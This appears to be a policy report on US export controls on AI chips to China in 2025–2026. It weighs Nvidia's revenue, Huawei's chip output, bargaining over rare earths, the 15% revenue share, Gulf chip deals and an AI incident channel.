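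Once a Chinese company has paid to switch to Huawei's chips, the cost of switching back protects Huawei from American competitors. Michael Daugherty, a business executive, says in the RealClearMarkets op-ed that developers who have rebuilt their software around other chips "rarely revert". This is a good argument against banning sales, but also against allowing them unpredictably. After Washington reversed itself on the H20 in 2025, Chinese companies had reason to begin moving their software even while they could still buy American chips.

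### How much research Chinese sales would fund

Designing a new chip costs the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so a larger market makes it easier to pay for the next design. ITIF argues that the U.S. market alone is too small to support leading technology companies. If that is right, giving up sales in China would reduce American profits and slow American chip design.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that licensed sales to China of Hopper chips such as the H200 came to $2.4 billion, about 2% of the total.

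The table compares this with Nvidia's position before the controls and with two versions of an open market. The open-market rows treat Huang's 2025 estimate of $50 billion for China's AI market as a yearly figure and hold Nvidia's other sales constant.

| Case | Sales to China per quarter | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022, before the controls (all products, average quarter) | $1.8 billion | 26% |
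| Licensed Hopper sales, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2% |
| Open market, Nvidia sells half of it | $6.3 billion | 5% |
| Open market, Nvidia sells 95% of it | $11.9 billion | 9% |

China's share fell so much mainly because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew more than twentyfold. In dollars, the licensed Hopper sales exceeded Nvidia's average quarterly sales to China before the controls, a figure that also included gaming graphics cards.

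Even the best case in the table would probably make little difference to Nvidia's research. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. That is almost 12 times what it earned from the licensed chips. Nvidia also forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, without counting on any more sales of those chips. The expected increase of $14 billion in three months is more than it would make from 95% of Huang's market.

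The gain would be smaller still if chips were scarce. AI Frontiers notes that American AI companies have faced shortages and compete with foreign buyers for supply. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, sales to China mostly replace sales to other buyers.

ITIF's revenue argument is a weak reason for selling to China at present, but it may apply in other circumstances. A fall in AI spending would make the Chinese market more valuable to Nvidia, and a smaller American chipmaker may need that market more than Nvidia does. ITIF was also writing about a January 2025 rule, since scrapped, that would have capped sales to about 120 other countries. Losing part of that much larger market would have threatened research budgets far more than losing China.

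### What Huawei gains from lost orders

When Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, some of their money goes to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which can spend it on research and factories. These chipmakers also gain users who report faults, write missing software and train engineers to work with the chips. Nvidia built up CUDA in much this way, and Huang fears that Huawei could do the same, protected by an American ban.

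The money could be significant. ITIF reports that the Chinese government created a semiconductor investment fund of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024. A year of licensed Hopper sales at the autumn 2026 rate would come to $9.6 billion, about a fifth of that. Huang's entire $50 billion market would exceed the fund in one year. Only part of this revenue would be profit, but sales also bring customers, which a subsidy does not.

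However, Chinese makers can benefit from orders that American companies lose only if they can fill them. AI Frontiers gives an estimate of 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and says this fell far short of Chinese demand. Suppose Chinese companies wanted the equivalent of two million such chips and domestic makers could supply 800,000. American companies could then sell China the equivalent of 1.2 million without taking any sales from Huawei. Those chips would all add to China's computing power, and only sales beyond that point would replace Chinese chips.

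ITIF's support for strict controls on chipmaking equipment therefore weakens its case for looser controls on chips. If the equipment controls work, Huawei cannot expand much, as Allen argued of Chinese chip designers in 2022, so it gains less from the orders Nvidia loses. ITIF expects China to find ways around some of the equipment controls over time, so it could answer that the United States should keep its Chinese customers until then. Whether keeping them is worth giving China more computing power in the meantime depends on how long the equipment controls remain effective.

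An engineer who has enough Nvidia chips has little reason to spend months fixing software for Huawei's Ascend chips. American sales could therefore slow the improvement of Huawei's software even if Huawei still sells every chip it makes and loses no revenue. Of the three claimed benefits of selling to China, keeping developers dependent on CUDA and depriving Huawei of their help with its software are more convincing than earning money for research.

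### A Chinese model on an American chip

Buyers of American chips do not necessarily use the rest of the American AI stack, such as its models. AI Frontiers reports that of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Some of these models compete with American ones. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models overtook those of the American company Meta as the world's most popular open-source family. Many Qwen users are Western companies that run the models on American chips.

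AI Frontiers argues that officials drew the wrong lesson from Huawei's success with 5G mobile networks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said that other countries rejected Western alternatives because the United States had no good package to offer. But a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use the Huawei software that comes with it. An AI chip will run almost anyone's model, and the American supplier has no say in which one after the sale.

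Dean Ball, the main staff author of the order on AI exports, sees the same risk. He has written that the United States could help pay for data centres abroad "only to find that the infrastructure is being used to run models from China". He proposes that American model developers build and run services abroad with chip suppliers and data centre operators, as OpenAI has begun to do for some governments.

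Ball's solution might work in third countries but offers little in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models and the American stack is mostly chips and CUDA. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in July 2025 that by selling the H20 "we are simultaneously solving China's biggest bottleneck on AI development".

A supporter of integration can reply that chips and CUDA are worth keeping even if the models are Chinese. A model tuned for Nvidia chips will tend to run best on them, so its adoption abroad brings customers to Nvidia. A model tuned for Ascend would do the same for Huawei. The Western companies running Qwen on American chips are some evidence for this. But a supporter who argues this concedes that Nvidia can do well in chips while American developers lose market share in models, so the argument cannot support Krishnan's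 equation in general.

### Renting out chips in American data centres

AI Frontiers proposes that the United States rent out more computing power and sell fewer chips. Foreign customers would use chips in data centres in the United States or closely allied countries, an idea it takes from researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. American companies would earn a steady income instead of a single payment. They could check who their customers were and watch for prohibited uses, such as very large training runs. They could also let customers use American models without handing over the weights.

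Renting chips to Chinese developers through the cloud would give the United States much better control over supply than selling them, because a cloud provider can close an account if relations break down, while a chip in a Chinese data centre would keep working. If the aim is to make those developers dependent, renting would therefore be more reliable.

AI Frontiers lists the power to prevent China from renting chips among the advantages of its rental plan, so for China the plan could amount to a ban on both sales and rentals. Such a ban would leave Huawei with the captive market that supporters of integration worry about. If Chinese companies could rent chips, they would gain computing power to train rival models, which is the main complaint about selling to them. Renting makes either policy easier to enforce, but the government would still have to decide how much computing power Chinese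 companies should have.

Some countries would also refuse to depend on data centres abroad. AI Frontiers accepts that they would want their own, and it suggests Ball's partnerships for them. China's government would presumably be among the most reluctant to let its companies keep important systems in American data centres.

### Buying American chips while replacing them

Daugherty compares dependence on American chips with the world's reliance on the dollar, which gives Washington influence over countries that would rather not grant it. The comparison is only partly right, because banks need access to the dollar system every day and the United States can cut them off at once. A Chinese company that already has Nvidia's chips can keep using them without Nvidia's permission. A threat to stop sales affects only its future purchases, repairs and software updates, and it has several years to prepare.

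China can use those years to build its own chips, which Allen thinks it always planned to do. ITIF largely agrees that this is China's goal, and reports that China seeks to be at least 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by the end of the decade.

In an April 2026 interview that Croucher describes, Huang said that China already has plenty of energy and chips and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. On this view, a ban denies China little, and selling at least keeps its developers on American technology. But the more easily China can manage without Nvidia, the less it depends on Nvidia, and the less the United States gains by selling. Both claims can hold only if Chinese companies could do without Nvidia's chips but prefer them because they are cheaper or easier to use. That dependence is real but weak, because a determined government can override the companies' preference.

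Chinese regulators pressed companies to stop ordering the H20 after Lutnick's remark about addiction, which the Chinese government reportedly found insulting. They later restricted purchases of the H200 too. If Beijing limits imports to the chips that domestic makers cannot yet supply, American sales will fill the shortage while Huawei keeps its customers and revenue. Integration depends on Chinese companies being free to choose American chips over Chinese ones, and the United States does not control that.

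## What can the United States get by trading chip access?

Supporters of leverage judge a chip control by what the United States can get for changing it. They can live with a strict policy or a loose one, so long as Washington does not relax it for nothing. Officials can use the controls for this in four ways:

- easing a control in return for a concession, such as supplies of a scarce material;
- threatening or imposing a new control before talks, so that negotiators have something to withdraw;
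- allowing sales on condition that the chipmaker gives the government a share of the revenue;
- offering chips in return for commitments on AI safety.

### What makes a control worth something in a negotiation

A chip control gives the United States leverage over China only if Beijing wants the chips, expects to go without them unless it makes a deal, and believes that Washington will keep a promise to release them. If the chips are worth V to Beijing, and it sees a chance p of getting them without a deal and a chance q of getting them with one, then an offer of access is worth (q − p) × V to Beijing.

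Suppose, with invented figures, that Beijing values a year's access at $10 billion, sees a 20% chance of getting it without a deal, and sees a 90% chance that Washington would honour a deal. The offer is worth $7 billion to Beijing, because a deal raises its chance of access by 70 percentage points. If American officials then say in public that they want to sell the chips in any case, the chance of access without a deal might rise to 60%, and the offer would be worth $3 billion. If Washington has also reversed itself recently, the chance that it would honour a deal might fall to 70%, which leaves $1 billion. The case for integration can therefore weaken leverage, because officials who say that selling chips to China is good for the United States give Beijing reason to expect the chips without making concessions.

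V is also uncertain. A government trying to replace American chips may value access to them at well below what its companies would pay, as Beijing's pressure on companies to stop ordering the H20 suggests.

If Washington imposes a control just before talks, Beijing may also suspect that it was created to be traded away, and that making concessions to remove it would encourage Washington to impose more. Washington may suspect the same when China restricts its own exports.

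### The bargaining of 2025

The United States and China both imposed new export restrictions in 2025 and then bargained over lifting them. China relied mainly on restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in strong magnets for cars, electronics and weapons.

| Date | The United States | China | Link to AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Requires a licence for the H20 | Requires licences to export several rare earths | None stated at the time |
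| May to July | Restricts chip design software, then lifts the restriction | Holds back rare earths, then resumes some sales | Documented for the software, not for AI chips |
| July | Promises licences for the H20 | Announces no new concession | Asserted by U.S. officials afterwards |
| August | Asks Nvidia and AMD for 15% of their revenue from the sales | Gives nothing | Documented, but the companies pay |
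| October to November | Suspends a rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | Suspends new rare-earth controls | Documented for the rule, inferred for AI chips |

In April, the H20 restriction did not look like a bargaining move. The U.S. government said the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). AMD's MI308 chip came under the same restriction, as Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments, so it evidently did not expect a quick reversal. China's rare-earth licensing began a few days before the H20 restriction, in response to American tariffs, and neither measure seems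 to have started as a response to the other.

Talks in Geneva in May lowered tariffs, but Fortune (2025) reports that each side then accused the other of breaking the agreement. Later that month the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. The Wire China describes this as retaliation for China's hold on rare-earth exports, in a September 2025 account based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. After a second round of talks in London in June, Lutnick said the United States would lift such countermeasures only once rare earths began to flow. Kurtenbach and Weissert (2025) report a signed agreement that would make it easier for American companies to get Chinese magnets and minerals. Washington lifted the software restriction in July, after Beijing had agreed to resume some sales. This was the clearest exchange of 2025, and Washington was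 sensible to require China to act first.

Officials' accounts of the H20's place in these talks changed within weeks. In June Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and lead negotiator, told Congress that the rare-earths agreement was not a "quid pro quo". When asked whether the administration would ease China's access to advanced chips, he said it had done the opposite and cited the H20 restriction. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. Bessent then called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" and described the wider deal as a "mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted. Lutnick was more direct about the magnets deal, telling CNBC that "we told them that we would start to resell them", as NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) reports. Sacks also called it part of the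 overall trade negotiation.

Three senior officials said the H20 was part of the bargain, which is substantial evidence. But neither government published the text of the June agreement, and the July statements are hard to reconcile with Bessent's testimony. Either negotiators had already offered the H20 when he spoke to Congress, or officials later described a separate decision as part of the deal. The second is possible because Huang had met Trump only days before the reversal.

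In his July interview, Bessent also gave a different reason for approving the H20, saying that Huawei and others already made an equivalent chip. If that was true, V was small and China had little reason to make concessions for access. A chip that is harmless enough to sell is unlikely to be valuable enough to win a large concession.

By August each government had mostly restored access it had taken away in April. Chinese companies could hope to buy the H20 again, and American companies could buy more rare earths. The United States kept a new licence requirement, which an unnamed administration official cited to The Wire China in defence of the policy.

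### Fifteen per cent of the revenue

Trump confirmed on 11 August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would give the U.S. government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to the Associated Press' *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025). He had first asked for 20%. Unlike the other uses of leverage, this arrangement requires no concession from China. The American companies pay, although they may recover some of the money by charging Chinese customers more.

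The sums are small for the federal government. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and 15% of that is $690 million. A full year of sales at the same pace would bring in about $2.8 billion, roughly 0.04% of annual federal spending.

The legal basis was also doubtful. NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip sales* (2025) could not establish what authority the president was using or whether the payment counted as a tax. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The Wire China found that officials had approved some H20 licences before writing the arrangement into any rule, so Nvidia could ship to those customers without paying. In December the administration set a 25% charge on the H200.

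A revenue share also gives the government a reason to approve more sales, because it earns more when it does. A department judging an application on security grounds should ignore how much the sale is worth. Payment doesn't make a dangerous sale safer, and if a sale isn't dangerous, the security grounds for requiring a licence are weak. The best defence is that the government may fairly charge for the small risk that some sales carry. A fee meant to do that would vary with the buyer and the use, but this one was the same for every sale.

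### Rare earths and the autumn truce

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. In a short dispute, this gives it more leverage than chips give the United States, because losing rare earths does damage faster. A car factory without rare-earth magnets may have to stop within weeks, while a Chinese AI company without new Nvidia chips falls behind only over months or years.

The clearest example is from the autumn of 2025. On 29 September BIS issued a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Until then, a listed Chinese company could often buy through a subsidiary that was not itself listed. On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which would have covered some products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material and included special review for materials used in advanced chips. Three weeks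 later Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* lists a suspension of rare-earth export controls among the truce's terms, and the White House announced that the United States would suspend the subsidiaries rule for a year.

The exchange of one suspension for the other is documented, but it relates to AI chips indirectly, because chips like the H200 already needed a licence for any buyer in China. The rule mattered more for chipmaking equipment and for goods that only listed companies need a licence to buy. Trump allowed H200 sales about five weeks after the truce took shape, but the published terms do not mention them, so any link between the truce and the sales is an inference.

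China had in effect traded three-week-old restrictions for relief from an American rule. It is less clear how far rare earths have weakened day-to-day enforcement of chip controls. A former official in the Biden and first Trump administrations told The Wire China that the administration "won't do much on export controls" before it had settled most of its trade aims. But BIS had also lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export control policy and licence applications, which would slow enforcement regardless of the trade talks. The administration still took some action. In August 2025 it required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to seek individual licences for equipment sent to their Chinese subsidiaries, and in November 2026 it issued the rule on remote access.

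The United States has not fully got what it bargained for, either. Financial News (2026) reports that the May 2026 summit in Beijing produced no specific agreement on rare earths, only a White House statement that China would address American concerns about shortages. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the White House was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels" when the two leaders met again in Washington that September. The leaders extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Each extension gives both governments another reason to avoid new restrictions. China has kept the rare-earth licensing it introduced in April 2025, so it can slow shipments again without announcing anything.

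### Selling access to the Gulf states and South Korea

The administration has used the same method with friendly countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it rescinded the Biden rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers for chip access, and began negotiating with governments one at a time. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates secured access to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and that Saudi Arabia got a comparable arrangement within a $600 billion investment package. If the Emirates' chips were all B300s, one year's allowance could support 38 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, based on the earlier estimate of 13,000 chips per run.

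The conditions for leverage are better met in the Gulf than in China. Gulf governments want the chips and have no chip industry to protect, and the Biden administration had shown it was willing to withhold them. It had required one Emirati technology company to remove its Huawei equipment and accept strict security conditions. Bauerle Danzman says the Trump administration agreed to lift restrictions on the same company. The Biden-era bargain was meant to keep chips and data away from China; since then, the leverage has produced mainly investment. Investment is a gain, but it does not stop buyers from diverting chips, and larger sales would give them more to pass on.

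South Korea would have been in the top tier under the Biden rule. It now faces conditions that include investing in American data centres, and Commerce Department officials have cited the Gulf deals as the template. Seoul has more to bargain with than the Gulf states do, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the high-speed memory inside Nvidia's chips. Washington also wants its ally's help with China. It has asked South Korean companies to limit their business there, and they may be less willing to do so if they also have to pay for access to American chips.

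### Chips in exchange for safety commitments

Prominent proposals to use American technology to win agreement on AI risks mostly offer something other than chips. Sullivan, who wants to use a U.S. lead in talks with China on AI risks, told The Wire China that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". Aschenbrenner proposed in his 2024 essays that the United States and its allies first build a clear lead, then offer to share the peaceful benefits of very advanced AI with China in return for restraint. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a coalition of democracies that would block rivals' access to chips while offering AI's benefits to countries that support it. All three treat keeping the chips as the source of American influence, and none proposes trading them.

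Trading chips for promises about AI development would be harder to carry out than trading them for magnets. American companies can count magnets as they arrive. Inspectors would need access to data centres and records that both countries guard closely to check a promise to test models or keep training runs below a certain size. Washington could release chips in instalments and stop after a violation, but the chips already delivered would keep working and add to the capability that the promise was meant to restrain. Technology to report a chip's location would help only a little, because it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

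China would probably ask for the same commitments from the United States. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he says it would help China catch up. His position rules out the larger bargains for now and leaves smaller ones, such as sharing information about accidents.

After their Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents, with a dialogue to follow in November. Bessent had proposed that each tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Bessent presented the idea as a way to communicate, not a treaty. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According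 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue, to be held in Shenzhen, would also cover sharing testing methods.

None of these reports ties the channel to chips. Jamieson Greer, the U.S. trade representative, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to revisit those controls. He called the chips "the crown jewels of American technology" in an interview quoted in Reuters' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). The administration's denial deserves some caution, since Bessent denied an exchange in June 2025 and described one in July. But nobody has produced evidence of a trade, and a simpler explanation is that both governments benefit from knowing whether a dangerous incident was an accident,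 so neither needed a concession to agree. The channel therefore shows that the United States can get a modest safety measure without offering chips, but not whether offering them could get a stronger one.

### The older rule against trading security controls

Until 2025, American officials generally kept security controls out of trade negotiations. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, says China had tried for more than 40 years to make the controls a negotiable part of the trade relationship. "They have finally succeeded," he wrote after the H20 reversal. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, says China had long accused the United States of using the controls for economic leverage, and American officials had always denied it.

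There are practical reasons for the rule. The United States asks allies to give up sales for security, and Padilla expects them to wonder why they should if Washington will trade away its own restrictions. A country that has won relief by retaliating will also be more likely to retaliate again. The events of autumn 2025 fit that worry well: the United States issued a new rule, China retaliated, and the United States then suspended the new rule.

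But the rule had exceptions. In 2018 Trump lifted a ban on sales to ZTE after an appeal from Xi, though the company had to pay a large fine and change its management. In November 2023 the Biden administration took a Chinese police forensics institute, which the United States had listed over human rights abuses, off the Entity List as China agreed to cooperate against fentanyl. Each case concerned a single organisation, and neither changed what chips China as a whole could buy. The H20 reversal went further because it made the control on a whole class of chip part of a trade deal.

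Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan before leaving in August 2025, told The Wire China that the idea of controls aimed at the Chinese military is "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", and that the controls are really about economic competition. If he is right, trading them for an economic gain would not betray a principle. His claim is too sweeping, given the Chinese military's procurement records. Still, controls on a whole country have always had economic effects that officials have had to weigh.

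### Extraction or strategy?

Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, argues that the administration has no coherent aim in its technology contest with China. She writes that people can reasonably disagree about whether denying China chips slows it down or speeds up its search for replacements. In her view, the administration is avoiding that debate and selling access to whoever will pay. The Biden administration used many of the same tools, but it stated its objective and set detailed rules that companies and allies could plan around.

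She cites government decisions and company behavior as evidence that deal-making has displaced strategy. In January 2026 the administration pushed out the head of the BIS office responsible for a rule on Chinese software in cars, and the Commerce Department dropped planned restrictions on Chinese drones. She thinks the administration did this deliberately, because commitments made through formal rules are hard to trade away later. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying also rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that the company saw more to gain from access to officials.

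Her most serious charge concerns private gain. The administration agreed to lift restrictions on the Emirati company around the time that MGX, an investment firm with the same chairman, bought $2 billion worth of cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial. Its co-founders include Trump, his envoy Steve Witkoff, who brokered the chip agreement, and their sons. She draws on the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon, who argue that such arrangements are the purpose of the administration's deals, not a by-product. The timing and the people involved justify scrutiny, but they do not prove that the purchase bought access to chips.

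Parts of the criticism go too far. Bauerle Danzman writes that case-by-case review has turned every export into a negotiation, but the January 2026 rule sets numerical limits and conditions that apply to every applicant. Her account fits the 15% share best, because the government got money from American companies and China conceded nothing. It fits the rare-earth talks less well, because magnets matter to American industry and defence, and a government with a coherent strategy might also have traded chip access for them.

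Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chip access gives Washington as much leverage as either administration has assumed. Smuggling meets some of China's demand, better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, and countries increasingly gain from using AI widely as well as from training the largest models. All of this would reduce what China is willing to concede for access. But the British think tank accepts that controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing power, and Beijing's repeated requests to revisit them suggest that it still sees some value in having them eased. The think tank recommends that Washington and its allies combine chip controls with limits on large-scale computing, checks on cloud customers and restrictions on how people use finished models.

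Its point about consistency is more directly relevant to bargaining. Washington restricted the H20, allowed its sale again and then required a payment, all within about four months. Allied governments and companies cannot plan around such changes, and China has less reason to believe any promise of future access. Nearly 30% of sales at ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, go to Chinese customers. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch should keep giving up some of that business if Washington makes exceptions for its own companies.

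The administration's defenders reply that it has traded away only what it could safely lose. Sacks said in July 2025 that the United States was still withholding its best chips and called the H20 "heavily deprecated", and Trump called it "obsolete". Bessent added that refusing to sell would help Huawei build a "digital Belt and Road", meaning a network of countries that depend on Chinese technology. The argument about old chips is sound but incomplete. A trade can benefit both sides if the buyer values a chip more than the seller loses by giving it up, and an old chip may meet that test.

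The United States can get less from trading chip access if it withholds newer chips and the machines to make them. Kevin Xu, a technology investor and former Obama administration official, thought the H20 decision might lead to a "grand bargain" covering chipmaking equipment, rare earths, batteries and access to each other's markets, according to a Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral. A bargain that large would require the United States to offer newer chips or the machines, which China badly wants. Greer kept both out of the September 2026 talks.

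## Have the controls slowed China or helped its own chip industry?

Supporters of containment say the controls have slowed Chinese AI, while supporters of integration say the controls have built up Huawei. Both could be right, because Chinese companies that cannot get enough American chips buy whatever Huawei can make. A ban could therefore leave China with less compute overall while its chipmakers sell more. The two sides disagree about how large each effect is, and they make different predictions.

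| | Containment predicts | Integration predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip output | It grows but stays far below American output while controls on chipmaking equipment hold | It grows faster than it would have without a ban and in time meets Chinese demand |
| Chinese models | They trail American models because developers lack compute | They stay close to American models despite the ban |
| Chinese purchases | Companies keep seeking American chips | Companies switch to Chinese chips and do not return |

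The prediction about models is the hardest to test. Anthropic, which supports tight controls, has published two scenarios for 2028, and in the worse one China catches up using American compute. Someone who accepts that account can blame a strong Chinese model on weak enforcement, and a supporter of integration can blame slow Chinese progress on the equipment controls. Chip production is better evidence because researchers can estimate it separately.

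### How many AI chips China makes

The most detailed estimate of 2026 production by Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, then how many chips that memory would support. Its median estimate is 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million.

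Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the researchers converted both totals into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that speed is only part of a chip's value. The unit leaves out memory and software, for example.

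Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The table breaks down Huawei's estimated 2026 output by where the memory comes from. The last column uses Epoch AI's conversion.

| Huawei chip | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
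| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles and smuggling | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

By these figures, more than two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 compute depends on foreign memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the United States restricted its sale, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

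Huawei's revenue forecast does not fully fit the estimate of its output. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. That is $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. Huawei may sell its other versions much more cheaply, or one of the estimates may be wrong. The total also leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip output at 80%, so including them would raise the total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, still under 5% of Nvidia's.

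### How good the chips are

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the speed of Nvidia's H100 on 8-bit numbers and similar memory bandwidth. The H100 began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT on 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

The gap is smaller for inference, which depends more on bandwidth. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing speed per dollar. The smaller gap may be why Chinese chips have made more progress in inference than in training. Tom's Hardware finds that Chinese chips still fall short for training but are becoming competitive in inference.

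Huawei's chips probably perform worse than their specifications suggest. The specifications in the table imply that a 910C is about 80% as fast as an H100. DeepSeek researchers put its performance at 60% of the H100's, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, that argues for keeping the controls. Huawei's immature software is probably part of the reason. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

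Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, and it plans systems of 8,192. Tom's Hardware reports that the CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. China has plenty of electricity, so it can supply that power more easily than most countries. But larger systems also use more of the scarce chips.

### Limits set by memory and machines

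Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many chips Huawei can make, and restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how good each chip can be.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's processors. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that by the end of that year SMIC's capacity would no longer limit production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and thought large-scale Ascend production would need at most 20,000 a month.

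That left memory as the bottleneck. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites a forecast that this will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If so, the ratio of Nvidia's usable HBM to Huawei's Chinese supply will fall from 73 to 11 in two years.

Huawei's chips would then be the main limit. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, will fit about 224 million into the same area in Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI therefore expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times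 in 2026 to 9 times in 2028, which would cancel much of China's gain in memory.

Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but no more than 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts are uncertain because a new chip design or a better Chinese lithography machine could change them.

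The equipment controls also have gaps. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, first in phone chips in 2026 and then in Ascend chips in 2030. This would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. The controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei will need to stack several layers on large chips to reach its 2031 density target, and some of the tools for that step are restricted.

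### The American and Chinese shares of compute

Estimates of total compute show a smaller gap than estimates of chip production. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the U.S. advantage over China at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Together, these figures would give China very roughly 8–11% of the world's AI compute, although they come from different dates and may not count the same things.

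China has more compute than its chip production would suggest, largely because it uses many American chips, some bought legally, some smuggled, and some rented abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a South China Morning Post article, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud services at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure would be slightly more than Huawei's entire output that year. Estimates that assign compute to the country where the chips are located will miss most of this rented compute.

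A comparison with Nvidia alone also understates American production. Epoch AI found that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. Huawei would need more than two years to make that much at its 2026 rate.

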